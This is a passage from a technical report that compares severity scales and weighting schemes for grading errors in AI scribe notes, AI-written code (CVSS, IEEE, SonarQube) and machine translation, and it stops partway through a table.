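Grading the consequences of errors in AI notes is newer, and the scales are shorter. In the largest sentence-by-sentence check so far, Asgari and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) had fifty doctors annotate 12,999 sentences in notes that a language model had written. Fox and colleagues report that 1.47% of the note sentences contained a hallucination and 3.45% of the transcript sentences were missing from the notes. The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added or compared directly. Fox and colleagues also point out that the study has ties to a vendor.

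Asgari and colleagues separate *major* errors from *minor* ones. If "major" covers any error that could alter a patient's treatment, the half dose is major. If it covers only errors that cause lasting injury, the half dose is minor, and so are most errors that leave a patient in pain for a week. A two-level scale is quick to use and easy to explain, but the ratings depend on where the boundary is, so it has to be written down with examples on both sides.

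Fox and colleagues use three grades, which distinguish more finely among less serious errors. *Critical* errors could change a patient's care, *peripheral* errors have no plausible consequence, and *supporting* errors fall between the two. They graded their findings against a written rubric and kept the type of each finding separate from its grade. Unlike the four-class scheme, this scale concerns potential harm, since no real patient was involved.

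For each test note in their companion study, Fox and colleagues graded the severity of a fact and then removed it, so the omission took the grade of the missing fact. An auditor could do the same with a real consultation by listing the facts in the transcript and grading each one before opening the note. Grading the facts before knowing which ones the scribe had left out would make it harder to excuse an omission later.

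Harm scales also differ in whether they apply to single errors, as the UC Davis scale does, or to whole documents. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro describe a hospital project in which experts rated AI drafts of preanaesthetic assessments, the checks made before a patient has an anaesthetic. The experts rated most drafts positively, but judged that about one in six would have a negative effect on clinical decisions. Because each rating applies to a whole draft, it can't show which error was responsible or whether a reviewer caught it.

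### One halved dose on every scale

The table shows the grades for two errors in the same signed note, both found before anyone acted on them. The first is the half dose, 500 mg up to four times a day, or at most 2 g a day. The second is the invented double dose from the earlier table of repaired and altered errors, 2,000 mg up to four times a day. That allows up to 8 g a day, twice the usual adult maximum and enough to damage the liver.

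| Scale | What it grades | Half dose | Double dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCC MERP, as written | Outcome | B | B |
| NCC MERP, worst plausible outcome | Potential harm | About E | Up to I |
| AHRQ harm scale | Harm left after an incident | No grade (near miss) | No grade (near miss) |
| NHS England degree of harm | Actual impact | No harm | No harm |
| Hose and colleagues' four classes | Type | Same class as the double dose | Same class as the half dose |
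| Major or minor | Potential harm | Depends on the boundary | Major |
| Critical, supporting or peripheral | Potential harm | Critical, on a plain reading | Critical |

The potential-harm grades were assigned for this example. The NCC MERP grade of E assumes that the patient stays in pain and needs a change of treatment, and that the grader counts unrelieved pain as harm.

All four scales that grade outcomes or types give the half dose and the double dose identical results when applied as written, and so does the three-grade rubric. Under NCC MERP and the NHS scale no harm has happened yet, and AHRQ's scale does not cover near misses. In the four classes, both errors are wrong statements of the same kind. The rubric grades both as errors that could change what a clinician does, and it has no higher level for one that could kill. With a weight of 25 for critical errors, a reviewer who fixed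 the double dose and left the half dose would score the same as one who did the opposite.

Only the converted NCC MERP scale clearly separates the two. An event scale has five categories for harm and death, which a wrong dose can cause. It is less useful for minor faults. A misspelling that any reader would see through fits none of its categories well, while the rubric can call it peripheral. Keeping the rubric's lower two grades and dividing "critical" into temporary harm, lasting harm and death would cover both minor and severe errors. However, graders would then have to predict how bad an injury would be as well as whether one could happen.

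The rubric's "critical" rating for the half dose also depends on how the note is used. The clinician may have issued a correct prescription separately, in which case the patient takes the right dose and the error affects only later readers of the note. A grader who knows this might reasonably choose "supporting", but one who doesn't must guess, so the instructions should state whether to assume that the note is the only source of the dose.

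### What happens to an error after signing

In their February 2026 editorial, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that research on AI scribes has focused on time saved and clinicians' satisfaction and has yet to show whether the tools are safe. They want researchers to measure errors and harms systematically, and to find out what kinds of errors scribes make, whether those errors matter clinically, what causes them and how to reduce the harm.

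Tired and overloaded clinicians make mistakes in notes, and an AI scribe may prevent some of those while adding others, such as a misheard word or an invented drug. A severity scale can support a fair comparison only if the same graders apply it to both AI notes and notes that clinicians wrote themselves, preferably without knowing which are which.

They attribute the lack of evidence to commercial incentives. Many scribes fall outside the usual definition of a medical device, so no regulator requires a thorough safety evaluation and companies gain little by publishing one. One remedy they suggest is mandatory incident reporting for generative AI in medicine. If the reports used the existing harm scales, they would have the gap described above, because incidents would get a harm grade but dangerous errors that somebody noticed in time would not. Adding a field for potential harm would close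 that gap.

Sorin and Klang published a response in August 2026 that agrees with the editorial and extends its argument to what happens after a note is signed. Other clinicians read the note, and its contents are copied into later notes and summarised in referrals. Billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may also draw on it. If the note omits a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. If it omits the reason for a plan, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why. Hospitals already have this problem with text that staff copy from one record to another, and a scribe adds another source of errors.

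Sorin and Klang do not discuss severity grades, but their argument implies that a grade given when a note is signed can be too low. The grader sees one note and will tend to imagine one reader. Suppose the half dose passes from the note into a referral letter, and an AI summary of the letter shortens it to "paracetamol ineffective", leaving out the dose that could have exposed the mistake. A specialist who reads only the summary may move the patient to an opioid, although the patient never had a full dose of paracetamol. The grade at signing would probably have been low.

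When an error spreads, it may also get corrected, because each new reader might notice it. A pharmacist who sees a strange dose on a medication list may correct it at once. Sorin and Klang offer no figures on how often errors travel or how often somebody stops them, so it would be a mistake to raise every grade on the assumption that errors always get worse. They propose following errors from the visit through the draft and the signed note to later notes, orders, handoffs and patient instructions. At each stage, researchers would check whether the information was still correct and complete, whether anybody had corrected it, and whether it had affected care.

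Copying also complicates the rule that each correction counts as one error. If the half dose appears only in the original note, one edit removes it, but once it has been copied to a medication list and a referral letter, removing it takes three. A hospital measuring the danger in its records should count all three copies. If it is judging the physician's review, it should count one error, because the physician missed it once and had no control over the copying.

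## Severity levels from software defects, applied to accepted AI code

Software engineers can often run faulty code and watch it fail, while graders of clinical notes have to guess what an error would lead to. Software defect scales also have more fields than hospital scales, with separate entries for the severity of the failure, how soon to fix it, the kind of mistake that caused it and the conditions that trigger it.

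### Severity and priority

IEEE 1044-2009, a standard for classifying software problems (IEEE, 2010), separates a *defect*, a flaw in the code or another work product, from a *failure*, an event in which the software does not do its job. A defect's *severity* is the impact of the worst failure it has caused or could cause, as judged by the organisation that develops the software. Its *priority* is its rank in the order of repair. The standard has a separate field for the chance that the failure will recur, so severity does not include likelihood.

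A defect's severity and priority can differ sharply. A company will correct its own misspelt name on its home page within the hour, though the mistake breaks nothing. It may leave a crash unfixed for months if it happens only on a discontinued phone. Severity is the better measure of a code review, because priority depends on deadlines, customers and who is free that week, which the reviewer doesn't control.

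| Level | IEEE's sample definition, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Blocking | Testing stops until someone fixes the defect or finds a way round it |
| Critical | The defect disrupts essential operations, endangers safety and compromises security |
| Major | Essential operations suffer but can go on |
| Minor | The defect disrupts nonessential operations |
| Inconsequential | Operations suffer no significant effect |

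IEEE offers these levels only as samples. An organisation must record a severity for each defect but may define its own levels. It must also decide who assigns them, how to settle disagreements, and which reference standard, such as a specification or contract, determines what counts as a failure. These are sensible requirements for any severity scale, including one for clinical notes. IEEE made its standard inactive in March 2020, so it is a better guide to definitions than to current practice.

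Four of the levels in the sample ladder describe what happens to the software's operations, but the top level, "blocking", describes what happens to the testers. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that GitHub Copilot made to a frame-rate test script in Intel's camera software, librealsense. Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, so the script crashed, and the mistake remained for over three weeks. If the crash held up testing, it would rank above a security hole that exposes every customer's data. Auditors of accepted code would do better to drop "blocking" or record it in a separate field.

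IEEE's examples rate a login page without a password field as critical and text in black instead of blue as minor. But even IEEE applies its definitions unevenly. In another example, a security system's battery runs out because the design included no low-battery warning. IEEE rates the failure critical and the defect behind it only major, although by definition a defect is at least as severe as the worst failure it has caused.

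### Defect types and triggers

*Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) describes a widely used scheme, developed by IBM researchers, for recording what kind of mistake a defect is. The programmer who fixes a defect picks one of eight types and notes whether something was missing or incorrect. An *assignment* defect is a wrong value in a few lines of code, and a *checking* defect is a failure to validate data before using it. The other types are function, interface, timing, algorithm, documentation, and build, package or merge.

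The programmer has just repaired the defect, so the type records something they know. By contrast, Chillarege and colleagues regard asking where in the development process a defect arose as an opinion survey. IBM recorded severity separately, on a scale from 1 to 4. An assignment defect may set the wrong font colour, as in IEEE's example, or the wrong flow rate on an infusion pump.

The scheme also records a *trigger*, the condition that lets a defect surface, such as heavy load or unusual hardware. For a class of memory errors in IBM's MVS operating system, the records showed that the most common trigger was boundary conditions, meaning values at the edge of the permitted range. Timing had triggered only 12.4% of these errors, although many people at IBM had believed it was the main trigger. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that reading the code carefully would find more of these errors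 than testing on many machines.

Knowing what triggers a defect can help an auditor decide how much to blame the reviewer who accepted it. A reviewer could have found a crash that happens on every call by running the function once, but a conscientious reviewer might miss a crash that happens only under heavy load on one type of machine. The two crashes could be equally severe, so the trigger should not change the severity level, but merging code with the first is much stronger evidence of overreliance.

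### Turning a security flaw into a score

The most explicit severity scale in software is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS), which scores security flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer security response teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 starts from eight *base metrics*, each a question about the flaw with a few permitted answers.

The example is a real flaw that Liu and colleagues report in Microsoft's data-formulator. Copilot added code that builds a database query by pasting in a table name supplied by the user. Someone who types a command in place of a name may get the database to run it, an attack called *SQL injection*. The flaw stayed in the code for several weeks. The answers below are illustrative, not an official rating, and assume a public server with no login and a database account that can read and change everything.

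| Base metric | Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From how far away can someone attack? | Across a network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | No | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access does the attacker need first? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Does another person have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
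| Scope | Does the damage cross a security boundary? | No | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much protected information leaks? | All of it | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | Everything | 0.56 |
| Availability | How far can the attacker shut the service down? | Completely | 0.56 |

The formula is in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database. For a flaw that does not cross a security boundary, the calculation has four steps:

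1. Combine the three kinds of damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915.
2. Multiply by 6.42 to get the impact: 5.87.
3. Multiply the first four values together and by 8.22 to get the exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.
4. Add impact and exploitability, cap the total at 10 and round up to one decimal place: 9.76 becomes 9.8.

Each further kind of damage adds less than the one before it. The first step gives 0.56 for total loss of confidentiality alone, 0.81 for two total losses, and 0.915 for three. If there is no damage, the score is 0, however easy the attack is.

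NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* labels scores of 0.1 to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical, so this flaw is critical. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* explains that the newer version 4.0 groups the metrics into six sets and takes the score from a lookup table instead of a formula.

FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case, limited to outcomes they are confident an attacker could achieve. This is similar to the rule suggested earlier of assuming the worst plausible result for wrong doses.

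Separating severity from likelihood is harder. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from the Spanish security centre INCIBE-CERT, stresses that CVSS measures severity, not risk. But FIRST justifies the higher score for network attacks by pointing out that more people could attempt them, which is an argument about likelihood.

### The same flaw in four places

The base score is meant to apply to every installation of the software. Organisations can adjust it with *environmental metrics* that describe their own systems. The table rescores the data-formulator flaw for four invented settings.

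| Where the code runs | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Public server, no login, database account with full access | 9.8 | Critical |
| The same server, but only for people with an ordinary login | 8.8 | High |
| Public server, no login, but the database account can only read | 7.5 | High |
| One analyst's laptop, where an attacker needs an account and the data matter little | 5.9 | Medium |

The code is identical in all four rows. In the last row, the attack has to start on the laptop itself, and the formula halves the value of each kind of damage because the organisation has marked the data as unimportant.

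A fair audit would judge the reviewer by the setting they knew about when they merged the code, even if a colleague later moves the tool from a laptop to a public server.

The severity of an ordinary bug also depends on what the software is used for. A crash that is a nuisance in a script that prints a weekly lunch menu could kill someone in software that dispatches ambulances. An automatic checker that analyzes only the code gives both crashes the same label.

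A program can also pass every test and still contain a severe flaw. The data-formulator code would return the right table for every ordinary table name, so a reviewer who tried a few would see nothing wrong. The code lacked a check on what the user had typed, an omission as hard to spot on the page as a missing allergy in a note.

Liu and colleagues give another example, in which the AI agent Devin wrote a web request with no time limit. The code works whenever the remote service replies, but the program may hang forever if it doesn't. Devin added the request in December 2024, and it was still there when they checked the latest version.

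### Maintainability, functional and security defects

A *maintainability* defect makes code harder to understand or change, even if the program runs correctly. A *functional* defect makes the code crash or give wrong results. A *security* defect can let someone take unauthorized actions. Two studies of AI-written changes found almost the same proportion of maintainability defects.

| | Liu and colleagues | Cynthia and colleagues |
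|---|---|---|
| Sample | 302,579 saved changes (commits) by five AI assistants | 1,210 merged bug-fix pull requests by five AI agents |
| Issues added | 484,366 | 1,190 |
| Maintainability | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| Functional | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Security | 4.7% | 7.0% |

Both teams used *static analysis*, in which software compares code with a list of rules without running it. Many of those rules concern tidiness, and few could reveal that an invoice subtracts a discount twice. The proportions therefore reflect what the tools can detect as well as what the AI got wrong, and the table doesn't show that 89% of errors in AI code are harmless. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that functional and stability bugs were the kinds most often reported in earlier research.

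The severity labels complicate this further. The table below adds up the SonarQube labels that Cynthia and colleagues report for each agent.

| SonarQube severity | Bugs | Code smells |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker | 41 | 3 |
| Critical | 0 | 530 |
| Major | 7 | 275 |
| Minor | 0 | 156 |
| Info | 0 | 95 |
| Total | 48 | 1,059 |

The 83 security warnings are on a separate scale, with 7 high, 17 medium and 59 low. SonarQube found no confirmed vulnerabilities. Of the 574 issues rated "critical" or "blocker", 533 (93%) are code smells.

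This is odd because a smell is by definition a maintainability problem. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), "critical" covers bugs that may affect the running program and serious security holes such as SQL injection. Duplicate code belongs under "major", one level lower, with other flaws that slow developers down.

On IEEE's scale, most of the 530 critical smells would probably be rated inconsequential, since they do not affect operations. SonarQube's ratings also include extra work for developers, which IEEE's severity levels do not. Both approaches are valid, but a single scale that mixes them can't show whether a reviewer accepted a defect that could cause harm or one that only makes more work for developers.

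Maintainability problems are easier to grade by repair time. SonarQube estimates how long its findings would take to fix, and its total for the 1,210 pull requests was about 145 hours, or seven minutes each. These estimates are rough and miss the time that later programmers lose trying to understand the code, but they describe the harm from a duplicated string better than the label "critical" does.

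The line between the categories is not always clear. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the AI assistant Claude Code wrote a routine for the web-archiving tool ArchiveBox that loads saved information and ignores any error. They class it as a smell, but if a file is damaged, the program continues without the information and without warning the user. An auditor should grade it by that possible loss rather than by its category.

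### Severity of defects in merged AI code

The severity labels in the table above are SonarQube's own. The totals depend heavily on a few pull requests. Only 190 of the 1,210 added any issues, and one, by the agent Cursor, added 233 of the 1,190 issues. Cynthia and colleagues had no human-written fixes for comparison, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI agents do worse than people.

Liu and colleagues followed defects for longer. They collected public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity, and identified AI-written commits from explicit traces such as an assistant's name in the author field. They ran the checkers on each changed file before and after the commit, then looked for each new issue in the latest version of the project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there.

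This differs from the survival rate defined earlier because Liu and colleagues start counting only once the code is in the project's history. Their 22.7% is therefore the share of accepted errors that later work left in place. They also searched side branches, so some of the commits may never have reached the main program, and there's no record of whether anyone reviewed a given commit.

To check the method, two of the researchers examined 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were genuine, so roughly one in seven reported issues may be a false alarm. The published accuracy figures also imply that 48 of the 99 issues had survived, about twice the overall rate of 22.7%. The sample came from commits that the team had already verified, and the overall rate may be lower because a few commits contain huge numbers of short-lived issues. Whatever the reason for the gap, the overall rate is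 not a reliable estimate of the chance that a typical defect persists.

Liu and colleagues compare the defects that AI commits added with those they repaired, but do not give a survival rate for each type. The assistants repaired slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). However, they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they repaired, and more functional defects than they repaired. A team that tracked only the total number of smells might conclude that AI was cleaning up its code and miss the more dangerous problems accumulating.

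The cases they describe can be graded on IEEE's ladder. The levels in this table were assigned for illustration.

| Defect in accepted AI code | Time until repair | Type | IEEE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused variable in Stirling-PDF | One day | Maintainability | Inconsequential |
| Ignored loading errors in ArchiveBox | Hours | Maintainability | Minor, or major if the lost information matters |
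| Undefined constant in a librealsense test script | Over three weeks | Functional | Blocking for testers, inconsequential for users |
| Undefined variable in one Firecrawl function | 42 days | Functional | Major |
| SQL injection in data-formulator | Several weeks | Security | Critical |

The unused variable and the SQL injection are easy to place on the ladder. Defects in the middle rows are harder to place because the grader needs to know who uses the code and what for. The two maintainability defects disappeared fastest in these cases. Liu and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so they can't establish a trend, but they are a reason to measure repair times separately for each severity level.

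*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) compared accepted and rejected AI pull requests that drew no discussion. Among those by OpenAI's Codex, 29.8% of accepted requests and 46.6% of rejected ones increased the number of code quality issues. Maintainers may have filtered out some poor code, but the study concludes that such issues do not indicate which requests maintainers will accept. It did not grade the issues by severity.

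In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) examined more than 500,000 Python and Java samples and sorted the defects with IBM's scheme. They found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in the AI code than in the human code. This is evidence about what AI models write before any reviewer could reject it.

None of these studies had people grade the AI's defects by consequence and then check which ones reviewers let through. The data to do this may already exist, because a pull request often preserves both the agent's first version and the version that maintainers merged. Researchers could grade the defects in the first version against the specification, check which ones remain in the merged version, and calculate the share that survived, weighted by severity. They would need to exclude projects that combine all the changes into one before merging and keep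 no record of the earlier versions.

### What graders of text can borrow

The easiest idea to carry over is the trigger, the event that would turn an error into harm. A grader can write the trigger next to the grade for each error in a clinical note, such as "a pharmacist fills the prescription from the plan". A second grader who disagrees can then say that pharmacists never see the plan, which is more useful than arguing over whether the error is "major".

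Graders can also borrow the split between impact and exploitability. Errors in notes rarely involve an attacker, so *exposure* is a better word for the second part, meaning how easily the error could get past the next reader and affect someone. The double dose of paracetamol could do far more damage than the half dose, but 2,000 mg looks wrong and a pharmacist may well query it. The half dose is 500 mg, an ordinary dose that nobody is likely to question.

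Graders should not borrow the CVSS step that adds ease of exploitation and impact into one score. Under CVSS, a minor information leak that anyone on the internet can trigger scores 5.3. A complete takeover scores 6.0 if the attacker needs physical access, administrator rights, help from another user and favourable conditions. Both are rated "medium", so a grader who wants to know what a reviewer missed needs to see the two parts separately.

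Failures are harder to reproduce with a clinical note than with code. An engineer can type a malicious table name into a test copy of data-formulator and see what the database does, and a sceptical colleague can repeat the test a minute later. A clinical note can't be run, so the nearest equivalent is to give it to pharmacists in a simulation and count how many would dispense the wrong dose. That takes weeks, and another group might respond differently.

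Errors in text are also harder to correct after release than errors in code. Fixing a bug removes it from every later run of the updated program, and CVSS has a metric that lowers the score when an official patch exists. A hospital can correct its own copy of a discharge letter, but the patient may still be following the printed one at home.

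## Turning severity levels into weights and scores

Before adding up a list of graded errors, someone has to decide how many minor errors equal one critical error. That decision turns severity levels into severity weights. It can also determine which reviewer, or which kind of error, looks worse, even if everyone agrees on the grades.

### Levels have an order but no distances

Severity levels form an *ordinal scale*, which ranks things without specifying how far apart they are. For example, you can know the finishing order of a race without knowing whether the winner led by a second or an hour. A grader who marks three errors minor, major and critical has ranked them, but hasn't recorded whether the step from major to critical is bigger than the step from minor to major.

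Minutes, money and days in hospital are measured in units, so ten minutes of wasted work is exactly twice five minutes. Severity levels numbered 1, 2 and 3 only have an order, so level 2 isn't necessarily twice as severe as level 1. Numbering them 1, 5 and 25 or 1, 10 and 1,000 would keep the same order, and nothing in the grader's work gives a reason to prefer one set over another.

Some findings hold under any weights that keep the severity levels in order. For example, if seven notes had an omission at level 4 or above, the count is still seven after the levels are renumbered. But totals and averages depend on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, three cosmetic errors add up to the same score as one harmful error, while with weights of 1, 5 and 25 it takes twenty-five.

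A weight therefore sets how much one kind of damage counts relative to another. An organisation may have good reasons for its weights, but they have to come from outside the severity scale, from what errors cost or from what experts think of them.

### The weights behind translation scores

The best-known weights for errors in text come from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. The team, all at Google Research, adapted the MQM framework to compare ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Human translators had produced some of the sets. Machine translation systems from the 2020 contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, had produced the others. Scoring worked like this:

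1. Professional translators read each segment, which is one or more sentences, in the context of its document. They highlighted every error and gave it a category and a severity.
2. A *major* error cost 5 points. It may mislead the reader by changing the meaning, or it sits in a visible or important part of the text. A *minor* error, which readers would notice but which wouldn't mislead them, cost 1. A *neutral* mark recorded a translator's personal preference and cost nothing.
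3. A minor punctuation error cost only 0.1.
4. If a segment was too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors, the translator marked the whole of it as a *non-translation*, for 25 points.
5. Translators marked at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe. Five major errors cost 25 points, so that was the worst score a segment could get.
6. Three translators scored each segment, and the average of their totals became its score. A system's score was the average over its segments.

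Suppose a segment has one word that changes the meaning, two clumsy phrases and the wrong style of quotation mark. It scores 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1, and a lower score is better.

The discount for punctuation has a large effect. Punctuation accounted for 20.3% of the errors that translators marked in the English–German set but less than 2% of the machine translations' penalty points. Freitag and colleagues reasoned that errors in spacing and quotation marks don't change the meaning and are easy for software to correct. A comma error that changes the meaning counts as major and adds the full 5 points. Without that exception, the critical punctuation errors that Transius allows for would barely affect the score.

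The weight of 5 for major errors reappears in many later scales, but it doesn't measure harm. Freitag and colleagues kept minor errors at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, and resampled the data to see how stable the ranking of the translations was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing the systems. The earlier MQM guidelines had recommended 1 for minor errors, 10 for major errors and 100 for critical ones.

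Stable rankings are a sensible aim for a contest, but that aim probably discourages heavy weights on rare errors, because a few such errors could then decide the ranking. This is a problem for a harm scale, which is meant to catch rare, serious errors.

Freitag and colleagues also dropped the critical level, arguing that its meaning depends on how the text is used and that raters of general material would apply it subjectively. That reasoning doesn't apply to a hospital, which knows what its notes are for and can define a critical error in advance.

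In their results, the ranking depended mostly on major errors, the heavier category. Ranking the ten translations by major errors alone gave the full ranking except for one swap of neighbours in each language pair. Ranking the Chinese–English set by minor errors alone put one of the two human translations last, although it came second overall.

### How many minor errors equal a critical one?

Later users mostly kept the weights of 1 and 5 but disagreed about the weight for more severe errors. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in a WMT contest on estimating translation quality, gives the contest's formula, which assigns critical errors a weight of 10. *LQM* (2026), a variant of MQM that sorts errors by linguistic level, uses 25. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues also used 25 when they graded AI translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen in *Evaluating LLM-Based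 Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026). The European Parliament's multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500 become 1, 3 and 30 when divided by 50.

Other scales number the severity levels and add up the numbers. *IndicMT Eval* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) used five levels, weighted from 1 to 5, for translations into five Indian languages. Its descriptions of the lowest and highest levels nearly match, word for word, those of Freitag and colleagues for minor and major errors. These errors therefore keep their weights of 1 and 5, with three evenly spaced levels between them.

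*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes the four-point severity scale in WMT's 2026 guidelines. Level 1 is a slight change of wording that affects neither clarity nor intent, and level 4 is a distortion that leaves the translation unfaithful. Levels 1 and 2 count as minor, and levels 3 and 4 as major. Kim and colleagues' automatic scorer adds up the raw numbers, so four level 1 errors count as much as one level 4 error. They had no human ratings to compare with their scores when they wrote, so it was unknown whether people would accept that four-to-one ratio.

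| Scale | Levels that cost points | Weights | Lowest-level errors that equal one top-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier MQM guidelines | 3 | 1, 10, 100 | 100 |
| European Parliament | 3 | 50, 150, 1,500 | 30 |
| *LQM*; Zainaldin and colleagues | 3 | 1, 5, 25 | 25 |
| WMT 2023 quality estimation | 3 | 1, 5, 10 | 10 |
| Freitag and colleagues, without the special cases | 2 | 1, 5 | 5 |
| Sai and colleagues | 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
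| Kim and colleagues | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

Depending on the scale, the worst errors weigh between 4 and 100 times as much as the mildest. Some of that spread comes from different definitions, since the top level in the Parliament's scale is a text unfit for use, while the top level for Freitag and colleagues is any error that could mislead. But even the three scales that share the names minor, major and critical, and weight minor errors at 1 and major errors at 5, differ on critical errors, which they weight at either 10 or 25.

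*Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) tested four sets of severity weights on translations of emotional user-generated text. It adopted the set 1, 5, 10 as the most stable, with a ranking similarity of 0.27 against about 0.05 for each of the other three. Even 0.27 is a weak correlation, and stability is again unrelated to how much damage an error does.

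Automatic scores also depend on the choice of weights. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) had a language model label translation errors and then scored them with the weights of Freitag and colleagues. An automatic grader may score thousands of documents, but a person still chose how many minor errors equal a major one.

### The UC Davis score

The UC Davis pilot produced a score of this kind for AI scribes. Physicians rated the errors in 356 drafts from 0 to 5, with a separate rating for each of four types: accidental inclusions (real remarks from the visit that the scribe misattributed or should have left out), omissions, hallucinations and bias. The survey took a median of 38 seconds per note, which is short enough for a busy clinic.

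Taylor and colleagues scored each of the four error types as 1 − 0.2 × severity and added up the results. A draft with no errors scores 4. A draft with an omission rated 2 and a hallucination rated 4 scores 0.6 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.8. Because each step in severity lowers the score by the same 0.2, the formula effectively gives the five severity levels weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The score has several weaknesses. The first is that a draft with an error rated 0 gets a perfect 4, the same as a draft with no errors. The survey defined a rating of 0 as "negligible risk", and physicians gave it to real errors, such as advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never offered. The results table labels the same rating "no concerns". The published counts therefore don't show how many of the 242 drafts with a perfect score were free of errors.

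The even steps penalize serious errors too little. A draft whose only fault is a wrong dose rated 4 scores 3.2, the same as a draft with four trivial faults, one of each type. A draft with a single error rated 5, the level for serious and imminent harm, still scores 3. Taylor and colleagues report that 11 drafts scored below 3 and 19 contained an error rated 4 or 5, so at least 8 of those 19 scored 3 or more. A hospital that investigated only drafts below 3 would have missed them.

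Each error type also gets only one rating per note, so the score is the same whether the scribe left out one vital fact or six. A note can score 0 only if it has the worst rating for all four types, including bias, which physicians reported in 4 of the 356 drafts. A note with the worst ratings for omission, hallucination and inclusion but no bias would score 1.

Finally, the score describes the drafts, not the notes physicians signed, so it can't show how well physicians reviewed the drafts. Taylor and colleagues present the survey as a practical quality check that they had not rigorously validated, and expect other institutions to calibrate the ratings themselves.

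### The same ratings with steeper weights

Taylor and colleagues published the number of notes at every severity level, so anyone can apply different weights. The table gives these counts for omissions and hallucinations. The two columns on the right show the total number of notes at each level or worse.

| Severity | Omissions | Hallucinations | Omissions, this level or worse | Hallucinations, this level or worse |
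|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 36 | 33 |
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 64 | 41 |

There are 64 omissions and 41 hallucinations. Multiplying the number of errors at each severity level by the level gives 3 × 5 + 4 × 4 + 12 × 3 + 17 × 2 + 28 × 1 = 129 points for omissions and 109 for hallucinations, so omissions still lead, but by less. If each level instead counts three times as much as the one below, the weights are 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, and the totals are 538 for omissions and 569 for hallucinations. Hallucinations now score higher, even though the physicians' ratings are the same.

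| Weights for levels 1 to 5 | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 64 | 41 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 129 | 109 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 190 | 180 |
| 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | 538 | 569 |
| 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 | 2,788 | 3,033 |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 35,398 | 37,508 |

The hallucination total overtakes the omission total when each level counts about 2.3 times as much as the one below. If *r* is the ratio between neighbouring levels, the hallucination total minus the omission total is 2*r*³ + 2*r*² − 7*r* − 20, which is zero at about 2.33. The top level cancels out because each type has three notes there.

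That tie also explains why steeper weights don't keep widening the gap. Hallucinations' lead peaks at about 9%, when the ratio is around 5, and then shrinks as the three notes on each side outweigh everything else.

Changing very few ratings could reverse a lead of this size. If one physician had rated one omission 5 instead of 4, the omission total under threefold weights would rise by 54 points to 592, and omissions would lead again. A hospital shouldn't use this score to choose whether to ask its scribe company to work on omissions or hallucinations. The counts support only the conclusion that omissions are more common and the typical hallucination is worse.

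### When the weights can't change the answer

The right-hand columns of the first table show in advance whether the choice of weights could matter, because any weighted total can be calculated from them. The total is the weight of level 1 times the number of notes at level 1 or worse, plus the increase in weight from level 1 to level 2 times the number at level 2 or worse, and so on up the scale. With weights from 1 to 5, every increase is 1, so the omission total is 64 + 36 + 19 + 7 + 3 = 129.

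If one set of errors has at least as many as another in every row of those columns, its total can't be lower under any weights that rise with severity. Statisticians call this *dominance*. Neither omissions nor hallucinations dominate here, because omissions have higher counts in the bottom two rows and hallucinations have higher counts at levels 3 and 4. Accidental inclusions have lower counts than both other types in every row (1, 5, 14, 21 and 33, from level 5 down), so no reasonable weights could make them the main problem.

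The Galen translations show the same thing on a larger scale. Three AI models translated 10 passages from each of two works, one explaining Galen's theory of bodily mixtures and the other a collection of drug recipes. At least two specialists reviewed every translation and settled their differences by discussion. Not counting neutral marks, they found 103 minor, 33 major and 5 critical errors in the theoretical work, and 105 minor, 58 major and 57 critical errors in the recipes.

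| Weights for minor, major, critical | Theory | Recipes | Recipes ÷ theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 141 | 220 | 1.6 |
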